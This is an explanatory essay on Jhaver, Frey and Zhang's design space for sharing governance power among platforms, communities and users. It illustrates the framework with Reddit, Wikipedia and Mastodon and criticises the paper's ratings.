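# Jhaver, Frey and Zhang on how platforms, communities and users share power over social media

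## The paper and its five dimensions of shared power

Platform governance is the making and enforcing of rules on online platforms, such as who may join, what people may post, who may remove a post and who can overrule that decision. On most large social platforms a company makes the final decisions, but it seldom does all the governing itself. Volunteers moderate discussion groups, video makers delete comments under their own videos, and on some networks every server has its own administrator and rules. In "Decentralizing Platform Power", published in *Social Media + Society* in November 2023, Shagun Jhaver, Seth Frey and Amy X. Zhang describe such arrangements using what they call a design space, a set of dimensions for comparing existing and possible designs.

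Shagun Jhaver, an assistant professor of library and information science at Rutgers, studies how the design and policies of large platforms affect their users. Frey, an associate professor of communication at UC Davis, treats online communities as models of governance and is an affiliate of Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop, named after two theorists whose work the article draws on heavily. Zhang, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Washington, heads the Social Futures Lab. According to her department, the Allen School (2025), she draws on the design of offline public institutions to try to make platforms more democratic and easier to customise.

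Jhaver, Frey and Zhang start from a common complaint, that the companies behind the large platforms govern them centrally and with little accountability. The published article opens with the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. Over the following months, an estimated two million people, about 1% of Twitter's users, opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. Mastodon is plainly less centralised than Twitter. It is harder to compare with Reddit, where volunteers run the communities but a company can still ban any of them, because people use "decentralization" in several senses. It is unclear, for example, whether a network is centralised if its servers are scattered but one charismatic figure leads it, or whether a company-run site is decentralised if its members are politically active.

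Jhaver, Frey and Zhang narrow the subject to governance design, meaning how the people who created and built a platform intended its governance to work. This includes habits as well as software. A company that hosts everything may choose not to interfere in local communities, and that restraint is part of the design, although the company can abandon it much faster than it can rebuild its servers. They then ask how widely platforms vary in dividing authority between levels, and what this variation means for the value users get from a platform and the content they volunteer. Most of the article addresses the first question.

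### Three levels, and why the middle one

The top level sets conditions for the whole platform. It may be a company, a foundation or just a shared protocol, which is a published set of rules that lets separately run computers exchange posts and other data. The middle level consists of units such as Facebook Groups, YouTube channels or Minecraft servers, each with its own administrators and usually its own rules. Individual users make up the bottom level. A member of a Facebook Group answers to both the Group's administrators and Facebook. Political scientists call this multi-level governance, in which decision-making spreads vertically over several levels and horizontally over many units at the same level.

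Jhaver, Frey and Zhang concentrate on the middle because ordinary users can organise there, with or against each other and with or against the company. In 2016, for example, YouTube channel owners joined together to press the company over its policy of withdrawing advertising income from certain videos. Frey and a co-author described in 2019 how people who ran Minecraft servers, on which players build and explore a shared world, developed a shared collection of governance plugins (small add-on programs).

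Neither episode fits well into the two bodies of research that Jhaver, Frey and Zhang found. Scholars of platform governance study company policy, legal compliance and regulation, while scholars of community governance study how volunteers and users establish local norms. Each group acknowledges the other's importance, but Jhaver, Frey and Zhang find no general account of how the two kinds of governance replace, complement or obstruct one another, so they turn to political science for one.

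### Federalism and polycentricity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) defines a federal order as one that combines shared rule with self-rule. Member units and a common government each have final authority over some matters, and citizens have obligations to both. In the ideal case, the members' territories don't overlap and together make up exactly the territory of the whole. Reddit looks rather like this on paper, as a union of distinct communities under one company.

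From a taxonomy by the constitutional scholar Nicholas Aroney the authors take four distinctions:

- whether a member can leave on its own decision, as in a confederation, or cannot, as in a federation;
- whether the system arose when independent units joined together, as in Switzerland, or when a unitary government handed powers down, as in Belgium;
- whether the levels hold the same powers over their members or complementary ones;
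- whether all members have equal powers, rights and roles, or some have special ones, as in Canada or India.

Parts of this carry over easily. YouTube's channels, for example, form an asymmetric system, because the platform gives amateurs, established media organisations and contracted producers different resources and procedural protections. Exit carries over less well, since none of the paper's five dimensions covers whether a whole unit can leave and take its members along.

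The federal analogy has another difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither side in a federation can rewrite the division of powers alone, whereas the central legislature of a unitary state can typically take back powers it has delegated. By that standard, Facebook Groups and YouTube channels resemble the districts of a decentralised unitary state, because the company that runs them can withdraw their powers by changing its software or policies. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang allow for this by describing federations as a continuum from loose alliances to "administrative decentralization", where members behave like the branch offices of an organisation.

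The other concept they borrow, polycentricity, came out of a dispute over how to govern American cities. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) responded to the complaint that a metropolitan region has no government of its own, only many federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts. Reformers wanted to merge these bodies because they believed that overlapping jurisdictions duplicate services and so waste money. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors replied that overlap need not mean duplication, since agencies may offer similar but distinct services to different publics. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of a local police force.

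A decade later, Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, defined the idea more sharply, using a definition from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In a polycentric order, many elements act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the rules. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure has the ultimate monopoly of legitimate coercion. Elinor Ostrom's later research on communities that manage shared natural resources became the best-known application of the theory.

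Vincent Ostrom held that overlapping governing units are efficient only if the size of each unit suits the reach of the good it provides, the units can cooperate on joint tasks, and there is some way to settle conflicts between them. Online platforms do badly on the last condition. In *Designing for Multiple Centers of Power*, the preprint and longer version of their article, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang (2021) knew of no formal procedure on any platform for resolving disputes between communities, as opposed to individuals.

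Jhaver, Frey and Zhang find federalism inadequate for describing platforms. They argue that its scholars have focused on nations and neglected the smaller, far more numerous systems with several levels. Those scholars define federations by features such as a supreme written constitution and a system of courts, criteria that Jhaver and colleagues consider much too demanding for a website. Federalism also assumes that jurisdictions nest neatly, whereas polycentric theory allows for single-issue jurisdictions that cut across one another and gives private companies and voluntary associations a part in governing.

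The objection is fair to most modern work on federalism, but less so to the older tradition. Johannes Althusius counted families and guilds among the members of a federation in 1603, and Karl Renner and Otto Bauer devised federal arrangements for cultural minorities without a territory. Polycentricity doesn't fit perfectly either. It presupposes "critical supporting roles", and Jhaver, Frey and Zhang conceded in the preprint that these have no counterpart online.

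### The five dimensions

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang sort the differences among platforms with a middle level into four categories. Cross-level variation concerns how units deal with the top level above them and the users below. Within-level variation concerns how units relate to one another, including whether they can link up, as workspaces on the office chat service Slack can through shared channels, how hard it is for a user to move between them, and whether all have the same powers. Within-unit variation covers internal features, such as whether a unit's rules are open to outsiders and whether the platform's designers or its users created that type of unit. System-level variation covers features of the whole platform, such as how many middle levels it has, one on top of another. The article works out only the cross-level category in detail, in five dimensions.

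Overlap of jurisdiction is the extent to which the middle and top levels can take the same governing actions over the same matters. The owner of a YouTube channel can remove comments under the channel's videos. YouTube's staff can remove any comment on any video, and a site-wide filter catches some comments automatically. The company can do nearly everything the owner can, so overlap is high. Overlap is low on WhatsApp because end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages, which leaves the moderation of a group to its administrators. The company sets conditions for everybody, such as limits on forwarding, but group administrators have no part in setting them. Two other dimensions, autonomy and authority, describe which level prevails when the two disagree.

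Cross-cutting membership exists where several units at the same middle level can govern a user at once. Someone can join many WhatsApp groups and must follow the rules of each, whereas a character in the online role-playing game World of Warcraft can belong to only one guild, a lasting association of players. This dimension separates the nested jurisdictions of federalism from the looser pattern of polycentricity. Where people can join one unit without leaving another, units have less reason to compete for members, and people carry good practices between them. But a player may have several characters, so whether guild membership is exclusive depends on whether the character or the player counts as the user.

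Autonomy is a unit's freedom from control by, or accountability to, the level above or below it. Authority is its power to regulate or sanction the level above or below. Facebook Groups show how the two differ. A Group's administrators can remove posts and ban members, which gives them authority over the level below. They also have a good deal of autonomy from that level, because members usually did not elect them. Wikipedia's administrators have comparable authority over pages, but they lack this autonomy because the community can strip them of their rights. A Facebook Group has some autonomy from the company, which leaves most daily decisions to the Group but can ban it entirely. The Group has no authority over the company.

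A company may also promise its communities autonomy but still control them from a distance, by imposing reporting requirements or merely threatening a ban. Communities usually govern their own users through what the media scholar Nathan Schneider has called "implicit feudalism", in which the founder rules by default and members who dislike the result can only leave.

Authority over the top level is by far the rarest feature in the design space. Federal states often give their members this authority, for instance through an upper house where representatives of member governments can delay or veto decisions. Jhaver and colleagues looked for a platform that formally grants its units collective power over top-level operations and found none. The closest examples are advisory or bypass the units. Players of the space game EVE Online, for instance, elect a council that can only advise the developer.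 Influence without authority is more common. For example, after Black and LGBTQ+ streamers publicly criticised the live-streaming site Twitch for failing to protect them from targeted harassment, the company introduced phone verification and other features.

Support, the last of the five, is the money, labour, hosting and tools that a unit receives from the level above or below. Twitch hosts its channels and gives streamers a moderation tool that automatically removes inappropriate chat messages according to rules they set. Minecraft servers mostly have to find their own machines, and many rely on their members to volunteer as moderators and pay the monthly bill. Unlike autonomy and authority, support does not come from the literature on offline government. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang added it because it takes so many forms online. More support does not always bring closer control. On YouTube,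 amateurs and established media partners answer to the same guidelines but get unequal support.

### Thirteen cases and a missing table

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang developed these dimensions by going back and forth between theory and cases. They started from taxonomies of federalism and polycentricity, kept what seemed to apply online, and added findings from case studies and their own experience of studying platforms. They then applied the dimensions to 13 middle levels on 12 platforms (World of Warcraft has two). Each author explored the sites, read their moderation documents and characterised the middle levels independently before comparing notes. They discussed any disagreements and, if necessary, rewrote the definition.

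This method is reasonable for building a vocabulary but weak for testing one, because the same cases that helped shape the dimensions were also used to show that they work. In the preprint, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang explain that they discarded candidate attributes relevant to only a handful of middle levels. The published article gives no figure for how often the three agreed before discussion. They interviewed no moderators and measured no outcomes for this study, so it cannot establish, for example, that more autonomy makes communities better. They acknowledge much of this, describing their dimensions as "qualitative descriptions", not measurable indicators, and calling on others to make them precise.

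In the preprint they had been bolder. They first posted it in August 2021 and revised it in January 2022, and it contains twelve dimensions, each with a value for each of 12 middle levels (Bluesky's custom feeds, the thirteenth case, came later). Most of the cross-level values are high, medium or low, and a supplement gives a written reason for every one. The revision for publication moved cross-cutting membership into the cross-level group, which made five, and reduced the other seven dimensions to brief examples in the remaining categories. It also removed the ratings. Here are the ones for the cases described above:

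| Middle level | Overlap | Autonomy from above | Autonomy from below | Authority over above | Authority over below | Support from above | Support from below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Groups | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| YouTube channels | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Twitch channels | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Low |
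| WhatsApp groups | Low | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| World of Warcraft guilds | High | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Minecraft servers | Low | High | High | Low | High | Low | Medium |

The first three rows are identical, and the preprint gives the same seven values for Reddit's communities and for World of Warcraft's Communities, a more automated alternative to guilds. The scale is too coarse for much comparison, since a Facebook Group and a Twitch channel get the same values. Authority over users hardly varies either, as it is high for all twelve middle levels except Twitter blocklists.

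Some of the criteria are also questionable. For autonomy from below, Jhaver and colleagues looked mainly at whether users could report moderators or otherwise hold them to account. Facebook Groups got a "medium" because members can report a Group to Facebook for breaking the site's policies. But Facebook then decides what to do, so the rating reflects the company's power over the Group at least as much as the members' power.

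The clearest problem with these ratings is Minecraft's overlap of jurisdiction, which is "low" in the preprint's table and "high" in the supplement. This may be a slip, but either value is defensible. Server administrators choose the plugins, the content of the world and the members, and Microsoft, which owns the game, stays out of nearly all of these decisions, which suggests low overlap. The supplement rates the overlap as high because Microsoft manages each player's identity across all servers, so both Microsoft and a server's administrators can sanction the same player. The definition does not specify whether high overlap requires most powers to be shared or only one. Describing which actions each side can take would avoid this ambiguity, and the published article mostly does that.

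The preprint's treatment of membership raises a similar doubt. It classifies Mastodon's servers as exclusive because each requires its own account, but it classifies BitTorrent file-sharing communities as cross-cutting, even though they also run separately and keep their own members. The first classification seems to be based on accounts and the second on people.

### Three routes to decentralisation

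The published article sorts its 13 cases by how power came to have more than one centre. Eight are communities, groups or channels on a platform that one organisation hosts, including those on Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook, YouTube, Twitch, WhatsApp and World of Warcraft. Three depend on a shared technical standard that separately run servers follow: Mastodon, BitTorrent and Minecraft. The remaining two, Twitter's shared blocklists and Bluesky's custom feeds, are third-party services that users can add to a platform, so a market in governance can in principle develop. The article also mentions blockchains, which give participants a shared set of data, as related to shared standards, but includes none among its cases.

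Minecraft fits poorly in its group here too. Its code is closed, Microsoft validates every account, and its servers rarely interact, whereas Mastodon's servers exist largely to exchange posts. In both systems, somebody other than the top level owns the machines.

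## Reddit and Wikipedia: communities hosted by one organisation

Reddit and Wikipedia both depend on volunteers to govern communities that sit on one organisation's servers. Reddit is a company, and its users have created millions of communities on particular topics, called subreddits. The Wikimedia Foundation, a non-profit, hosts Wikipedia, whose units are its language editions. There were 314 active editions in January 2022. In the preprint, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang gave the two platforms the same rating only for authority over users:

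| Dimension | Subreddits | Wikipedia language editions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of jurisdiction | High | Low |
| Cross-cutting membership | Yes | No |
| Autonomy from above | Medium | High |
| Autonomy from below | Medium | Low |
| Authority over above | Low | Medium |
| Authority over below | High | High |
| Support from above | Medium | High |
| Support from below | Low | High |

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang rated Reddit's overlap high because moderators and the company's site-wide filters both remove content from subreddits. Moderators choose the topic, write the rules and pick their colleagues, and Reddit's staff don't monitor them closely. But their autonomy from the company is only medium, because Reddit can ban a subreddit that keeps breaking site rules, or "quarantine" it, which restricts access. Their autonomy from users is also medium, because users can report moderators, or leave together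 and start a rival subreddit. Moderators have little say over the company. The published article mentions a Reddit Mod Council, through which selected moderators advise the company but cannot sanction it. Support from above is rated medium because Reddit gives moderators hosting and tools but no regular access to staff.

The low rating for support from below is hard to defend, because support includes labour and a subreddit depends almost entirely on unpaid labour. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang reasoned that subreddits don't need their users' money, and treated recruiting moderators from among those users as an exception.

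On Wikipedia, the Foundation seldom intervenes in an edition's affairs and rarely closes one, doing so only if it fails to attract active users. This explains the high autonomy from above and the low overlap. Autonomy from below is low because editors can strip administrators of their powers. The Foundation supplies servers and tools. The preprint says the editions also rely on users' financial support, but donors give to the Foundation, which decides how to spend the money, so their donations reach an edition as support from above. The editors' work in writing the encyclopedia better justifies the high rating for support from below.

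Jhaver and colleagues classified membership in Wikipedia's language editions as exclusive because each edition keeps its own user pages and editing records, even though one username works on all of them. The same person can still edit both the Catalan and Spanish editions, but has to follow a different set of rules in each.

Subreddits and Wikipedia editions are also hard to compare because they are governed differently. A subreddit's moderators govern it, so it makes sense to ask whether members control them. On Wikipedia, editors make most policy through discussion, and administrators mainly enforce it. Wikipedia's low autonomy from below therefore refers to the administrators, but its high autonomy from above refers to the whole edition.

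### The 2023 protest on Reddit

Reddit and the Foundation could both interfere much more than they do. In the published article, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang write that bylaws bind the Foundation, whereas Reddit's boundary with its communities is undefined, "tacitly agreed upon" and open to renegotiation. The ratings don't reflect this difference. The events of 2023 tested the article's description of Reddit's boundary.

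In April of that year Reddit announced that it would start charging for its previously free API, the interface that outside programs use to read the site and post to it. Reddit quoted the developer of Apollo, a popular app for browsing the site, $12,000 for every 50 million requests, which he estimated could cost him $20 million a year. Some moderators relied on such apps. Those of r/Blind, a community for blind and visually impaired people, said they could no longer moderate on their phones.

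On 12 June, thousands of subreddits either restricted posting or went private, which shut out non-members. Most counts are 7,000 or higher, and Dataconomy's *New Reddit policy changes* (2024) gives more than 8,000. The organisers had planned a 48-hour protest, but many communities stayed closed for longer.

Reddit warned that it could replace moderators who kept their subreddits private. Many reopened them, some mockingly. For a time, r/Art accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Other moderators marked their communities "not safe for work" to disrupt advertising, and Reddit removed some of these moderators. The company exempted moderation tools and non-commercial accessibility apps from the charges, but otherwise the new prices took effect on 30 June as planned, and Apollo shut down. In July, amid a campaign to move the members of r/malefashionadvice to other services, Reddit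 took over that subreddit.

The low rating for authority over the company clearly holds up in this test. The medium rating for autonomy seems too high, because moderators lost the freedom to close their subreddits once enough of them used it against Reddit's interests.

Reddit later took control of the means of protest as well. According to Knobloch's *Reaction to protests*, moderators have had to ask the company since autumn 2024 before making a public subreddit private or marking one as not safe for work. Reddit's vice-president of community, Laura Nestler, justified the change by saying that moderators' instant control of these settings had been "used to break the platform and violate our rules" (Mezha.Media, *Reddit tightens the screws*, 2024). In 2025 the company also limited each person to moderating five high-traffic communities. The cap prevents a few moderators from accumulating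 power, but it also leaves fewer people who link large communities and could coordinate them.

Reddit's API became an issue again in September 2026. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, quotes the company's timetable: RSS feeds, which let people follow a subreddit from other software, would end on 13 November, and the remaining public API access would end in March 2027. Reddit blamed automated copying of its content, which Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, connects to the demand for AI data. Moderators' own bots have to move to Reddit's developer platform. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, who asks whether the new platform can support years of existing moderation code.

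Reddit offered funding for the move and promised alternatives for moderators who had relied on RSS. A developer quoted in Tsai's *Reddit to Remove RSS* (2026) was unimpressed that the suggested alternative was notifications on Discord, a competing network. In 2023 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the API would stay free for people who build moderation tools.

"Renegotiated" therefore overstates how much say moderators have had in changing the boundary. Reddit consulted them on some details and made exceptions, but no procedure required their consent, and the major changes since 2023 have favoured the company.

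### Wikipedia's editors and the Foundation

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation told English Wikipedia's editors that it was about to begin a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles, for readers of the mobile site who opted in. Editors overwhelmingly objected. They feared that errors in the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and they disliked text that bypassed the usual process of writing and correction. The Foundation paused the trial within days and said it had no plans to introduce summaries without involving editors.

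The editors got much more than Reddit's moderators had, though they had hardly more formal power. No rule obliged the Foundation to stop, so the episode is good evidence that the editors had influence, but not that they had authority. The Foundation also had less to lose than Reddit, since this was a small experiment and no revenue depended on it.

Earlier disputes were less amicable. In 2014 German Wikipedia's editors voted against turning on a new image viewer by default, and an administrator disabled it by editing code that the edition's pages load. The Foundation responded with a new level of page protection, "superprotect", which prevented even the edition's administrators from editing protected pages. It withdrew superprotect in 2015 after long protests. In 2019 the Foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator from that edition for a year, a kind of decision that the edition's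 editors normally make themselves. Several administrators resigned in protest, and the Foundation let the edition's elected Arbitration Committee review the case. The committee lifted the ban but did not restore the administrator's powers.

These cases cast doubt on the low rating for overlap. The Foundation can lock pages, ban users and change the software on every edition, but it rarely does. Under the published definition, overlap can still be low, because a top level counts as thin even if it merely chooses to take few actions. But under that definition, low overlap on Wikipedia depends on the host's restraint, as autonomy on Reddit does.

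The bylaws mainly set out how the Foundation's board is composed and works, and the board can amend them, so they don't remove that dependence. The Foundation's mission and its need for editors probably restrain it more than the bylaws do. Anyone may also copy Wikipedia's text under its free licence, so dissatisfied editors can continue the encyclopedia elsewhere. Many Spanish-language editors did this in 2002, before the Foundation existed, because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising.

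The language editions' medium rating for authority over the Foundation rests partly on elections to its board. Editors from all the Foundation's projects elect some of the trustees, but they vote as individuals, and the editions have no seats or votes of their own. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang concede that this is direct democracy for the bottom level and not representation for the middle. By their own definition, then, the elections should not raise the editions' rating, which leaves only the informal influence that stopped the summaries to support it.

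Editors have formal power over their administrators. When the preprint appeared, English Wikipedia's editors could remove an administrator only indirectly, chiefly through the Arbitration Committee. In late 2024 they added a recall procedure. If 25 experienced editors sign a petition within a month, the administrator must stand in a new vote or give up the role. German Wikipedia already had a similar procedure. The low rating for autonomy from below now fits English Wikipedia better than it did in 2021. But each edition makes its own rules, so a single rating for more than 300 editions hides a lot of variation.

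### How communities learn from one another

According to Jhaver, Frey and Zhang, one advantage of having many communities is that each can try out its own rules and tools, and others can copy what works. Their main example is AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags new posts and comments that meet conditions written by a subreddit's moderators, such as containing a banned phrase or coming from an account below a minimum age. A Reddit user wrote it in 2012 as an outside service that used the public API. Monteiro (2026) recounts in *Platform Federalism* that many subreddits adopted it and that Reddit later hired its author, who built it into the site. Every subreddit can now use it.

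Reddit, as the top level, spread a solution it had not invented. It could do so because its jurisdiction overlapped with the subreddits' and it faced the same problem of unwanted posts. The next such tool will have to start on Reddit's own developer platform, where the company sets the conditions from the beginning.

Communities learn from each other unevenly. New Wikipedia editions often start by translating the policies of older ones. But many platforms give moderators of different communities no official place to talk, and some moderators end up building tools that already exist elsewhere. Discord ran a Moderator Academy, with lessons, an exam and a community of fellow moderators, but closed it in 2022. A subreddit's AutoModerator settings are private by default, so moderators of other subreddits cannot simply copy them.

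Shared members may carry knowledge between communities where official channels don't. As evidence, Jhaver and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Wikia, a company that hosts wikis on subjects such as games and television series. Haiyi Zhu, Robert Kraut and Aniket Kittur analysed historical data on 5,673 of these wikis and found that those sharing more members with other wikis were more likely to survive. Sharing members could have helped or hurt, because people who belong to several communities bring good practices with them but have less time for each. Young wikis benefited from sharing members who were central to mature ones.

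Jhaver, Frey and Zhang attribute the better survival to the transfer of best practices. The finding about experienced members supports this plausible explanation, but historical data of this kind cannot establish the cause, because a lively subject might both attract people who edit many wikis and keep a wiki going.

### Implicit feudalism

English Wikipedia's recall procedure is a rare exception to what Nathan Schneider calls implicit feudalism, in which founders rule their communities by default. His article *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* describes rulers with absolute power over small communities, under a platform company with absolute power over them all. Competition between the communities is the main check on their quality.

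Schneider uses "implicit feudalism" to describe both the software and the habits around it. The software lets certain users set rules, censor and expel, but has no comparable tools for holding votes or hearing appeals. In *Implicit feudalism* (2021), Schneider, of the University of Colorado Boulder, contrasts this with a neighbourhood garden club, whose members don't normally talk in the formal language of their bylaws but can look up how to proceed when they disagree.

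Schneider (2024), in *Democracy On, Not Just Around, the Internet*, traces the pattern to early bulletin boards, chat rooms and email lists, which predate the large platforms. Companies kept it, and the special powers became a reward for moderators who worked for free. The closest things to accountability are complaints and the threat that users will leave en masse, which Schneider considers only sometimes sufficient.

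Anyone can start a new subreddit in minutes, but it is hard to move members there because the moderators of the old one keep its name, its archive and every subscriber who doesn't hear about the move.

Huffman made a similar criticism during the 2023 protest, when he compared the moderators to "landed gentry" and promised to change the rules that favoured them. The comparison was fair, but it also suited a company in dispute with those moderators. Reddit chose the replacement moderators itself, and its main rule changes since then have given more control to its staff, not to ordinary members.

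In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider extends the argument beyond the internet, claiming that people learn from feudal defaults to give up on democracy in general. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because Schneider relies on a tradition from Tocqueville to Robert Putnam that links clubs and unions to democratic politics, and that tradition concerns groups that meet in person.

Jhaver, Frey and Zhang argue in the preprint that most units have high authority over their users and should be accountable to a matching degree, but they rarely found such accountability. They want users to be able to report, elect or otherwise put pressure on local administrators. They also argue that a community sustained by its members can act more independently of the company and owes those members more accountability in return. Companies could check on moderators too, but the researchers found little sign that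 they do so except in the most public or serious cases.

Communities on a hosted platform can elect their moderators, as Stack Exchange's question-and-answer communities do, but elections may not be enough. Jhaver and colleagues cite research by Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill that found wiki administrators becoming oligarchies. Schneider would also give users and moderators more power over the platform itself, for example by requiring platforms to give users seats on their boards and by making it easier for volunteer moderators to organise.

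### Monteiro's platform federalism

Even a subreddit with elected moderators would have only as much autonomy as Reddit allowed it. Monteiro, a legal scholar, therefore calls Reddit a decentralised unitary state and proposes turning such platforms into real federations.

Communities would have primary authority over what people may post, how the software ranks it and which features the community uses. The platform would have only the powers on a set list. Monteiro leaves the list to each platform and its users but expects it to include child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to report, and coordinated manipulation, which a single community can hardly detect. It might also include a common rule on hate speech. If a community failed to enforce the common rules, the platform could first remove the content itself, then warn the community, then supervise it temporarily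 and finally ban it.

A "platform compact" would contain these terms. Representing users by community won't work for drafting it, because people belong to several communities and could create more to gain votes. Monteiro would instead convene assemblies that reflect the whole user base to draw up demands for collective bargaining with the company. Users would also have some leverage because communities could leave together and take their data with them. An agreed body or the courts would settle disputes. Reddit's intervention against the protesting subreddits would have violated such a compact, and the subreddits could have sought redress.

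Companies have little reason to agree to this. Monteiro points out that Meta spent heavily on its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, and chose the members carefully, but limited the board's binding power to individual cases. Under the proposal, Congress would let platforms keep the protection of Section 230, the American law that shields them from liability for what their users post, only if they adopted a federal structure. Monteiro prefers this to a direct mandate, which might not survive a First Amendment challenge.

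The more serious objection is that moderators would receive much of the power. Monteiro admits that they can be arbitrary or corrupt and that communities seldom give their members equal political power, but holds that breaking up the platforms' far greater power should come first. That order is reasonable if the company is the main danger to users. But a user whom a moderator has banned unfairly may have nowhere to appeal except the company, and a compact that protected communities from Reddit could close that route. The assemblies would give users a voice in the compact but not in how their own subreddit is run. A compact could require each community to hold elections or let members recall moderators, much as the United States constitution guarantees every state a republican form of government. This would limit communities' autonomy to make them accountable to their members.

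## Mastodon: independent servers that share a protocol

Monteiro's compact would give Reddit's communities powers that the company could not take back. Mastodon's communities already have many such powers because they run on their own machines. Eugen Rochko, a German developer, created Mastodon in 2016 as free software for short, Twitter-style posts. Anyone can install it, and each installation is a separate server with its own accounts, administrator and rules. The servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium recommended as a standard in January 2018. Other programs, such as Pixelfed for photographs and PeerTube for video, also use ActivityPub. People call the whole network the fediverse.

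### How a post travels

Suppose that Ana has an account on server A and Ben has one on server B.

1. Ben searches for Ana's full address, which combines her username with the name of her server. Server B finds her account and sends a follow request to her inbox, a web address where server A receives messages for her. Server A accepts and adds Ben to her followers.
2. Ana writes a post. Server A stores it and wraps it in a message announcing that she has created it.
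3. Server A adds a cryptographic signature and sends the message to every server where Ana has followers.
4. Server B fetches Ana's public key from server A and uses it to check the signature. Unless server B's own settings block the message, it saves a copy of the post and shows it in Ben's feed.
5. If Ben replies, server B sends his reply back to server A in the same way.

No central computer is involved, and Ana's post now exists in several copies. If she deletes it, server A sends the other servers a deletion request, but it can't force them to comply. Moderators face the same limit. *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) explains that moderators can delete a local user's post at its source, but if the post came from another server, they can remove only their own server's copy.

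Administrators decide who may join, what members may post, who moderates and which version of the software to run. They can also read members' direct messages, because Mastodon does not encrypt them end to end. Hwang, Nanayakkara and Shvartzshnaider (2025) recount in *Trust and Friction* that in 2023 US federal agents raided one administrator's home and seized the server's unencrypted data, including messages between members.

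Administrators also choose which other servers to deal with. They can "silence" a server, which keeps its posts out of public feeds but lets members follow individual accounts there, or block it completely, which users call defederation. If server A blocks server B, A rejects B's messages, hides B's posts and cuts the follow relationships between their members, even members who have broken no rules. Server B keeps running, and other servers can still exchange posts with both.

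Blocks are imperfect because someone on a third server can repost Ana's words to people on server B. A few administrators prefer an allow-list, which limits their server to contact with servers they have approved. This is safer but removes much of the reach people expect from a social network.

### The ratings

In the preprint, Jhaver, Frey and Zhang rated Mastodon's servers as follows:

| Dimension | Rating | Their reason |
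|---|---|---|
| Overlap of jurisdiction | Low | Servers may govern as they like if they follow ActivityPub |
| Cross-cutting membership | No | Each server requires its own account |
| Autonomy from above | High | The top level is only a protocol and code that anyone may copy and change |
| Autonomy from below | High | Administrators have total control, and users cannot report them to a higher level |
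| Authority over above | Medium | Anyone can influence the protocol and code, since both are open |
| Authority over below | High | Administrators are free to sanction users |
| Support from above | Low | The top level is too thin to give any |
| Support from below | Medium | Many administrators pay the costs themselves, but some rely on members |

The medium rating for authority over the top level is too high. An administrator can propose a change to Mastodon's code, but the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it, so the administrator has only influence. Administrators who dislike a decision can run a modified version of the code, as Darius Kazemi does with Hometown, but this is a form of autonomy rather than authority over the top level.

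Mastodon servers have high autonomy from below by default, but not every server does. Kissane and Kazemi's (2024) *Findings Report* on medium-sized servers describes three models of leadership: independent administrators who govern from the top down, cooperatives, and non-profit organisations that fall between the two. Members of a cooperative have a formal say that most subreddit members lack.

### How thin is the top level?

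Somebody still has to maintain Mastodon's code and own its name. In *The people should own the town square* (2025), the Mastodon team announced that the name, copyrights and other assets would go to a new non-profit, so that no one person would own or control the project. Rochko stepped down as chief executive that November and became an adviser. According to Mastodon's *The Future is Ours to Build* (2025), he received a one-time payment of €1 million for the trademark, other assets and ten years of work. Felix Hlatky now leads the project as executive director.

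The reorganisation has taken longer than planned. The German company that handles daily operations lost its charitable status, and an American non-profit is to hold the trademark until a Belgian association can take over. In February, Mastodon promised more news of the Belgian association before the summer (*Administrative updates*, 2026). In August, the project's trademark guidelines still required servers to disclaim any link with the German and American organisations.

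*Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) points out that none of these organisations can ban a user from the network or suspend an independent server. In that sense, Jhaver and colleagues were right to call the top level thin. But the Mastodon project can influence servers in other ways. Mastodon's guidelines (2026) restrict the use of "mastodon" in domain names, although servers that had such names before 13 May 2026 may keep them if they display a disclaimer. Software defaults probably matter more. Hwang and colleagues found that 82% of a sample of 803 servers used the privacy policy that Mastodon generates automatically.

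The project also runs the largest server, mastodon.social, which had 1,832,866 registered users in February 2024, or 20.4% of Mastodon's total, according to Spencer-Smith and Tomaz. The most prominent button on Mastodon's home page is for joining this server, and the alternative is "Pick another server". In July 2026 the project announced new terms for the servers it runs and promised that rules on moderation and appeals would follow in December (*Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, 2026). These apply only to people who use those servers.

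Mastodon's largest server has a fifth of all users, which gives it much less control than a company has over its platform. Still, the people who write Mastodon's software also govern that server. Jhaver, Frey and Zhang rated the servers "symmetric" because neither the protocol nor the code favours any of them. Their label for subreddits and Wikipedia's language editions, "informally asymmetric", would fit better. They did recommend that researchers measure such concentration, for example by calculating how unevenly members are spread across servers.

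### Moving to another server

The preprint says that users who change servers must leave behind "all their connections and prior content". This was already wrong about connections, because Mastodon users have been able to redirect an old account to a new one since 2019. The old server notifies the followers' servers, which normally switch the followers to the new account automatically. Users can also export the list of accounts they follow and import it at their new server. Their posts do stay behind, although they can download an archive. Roth and Lai, by contrast, overstate what users can keep when they write that users can change servers without sacrificing their content or networks.

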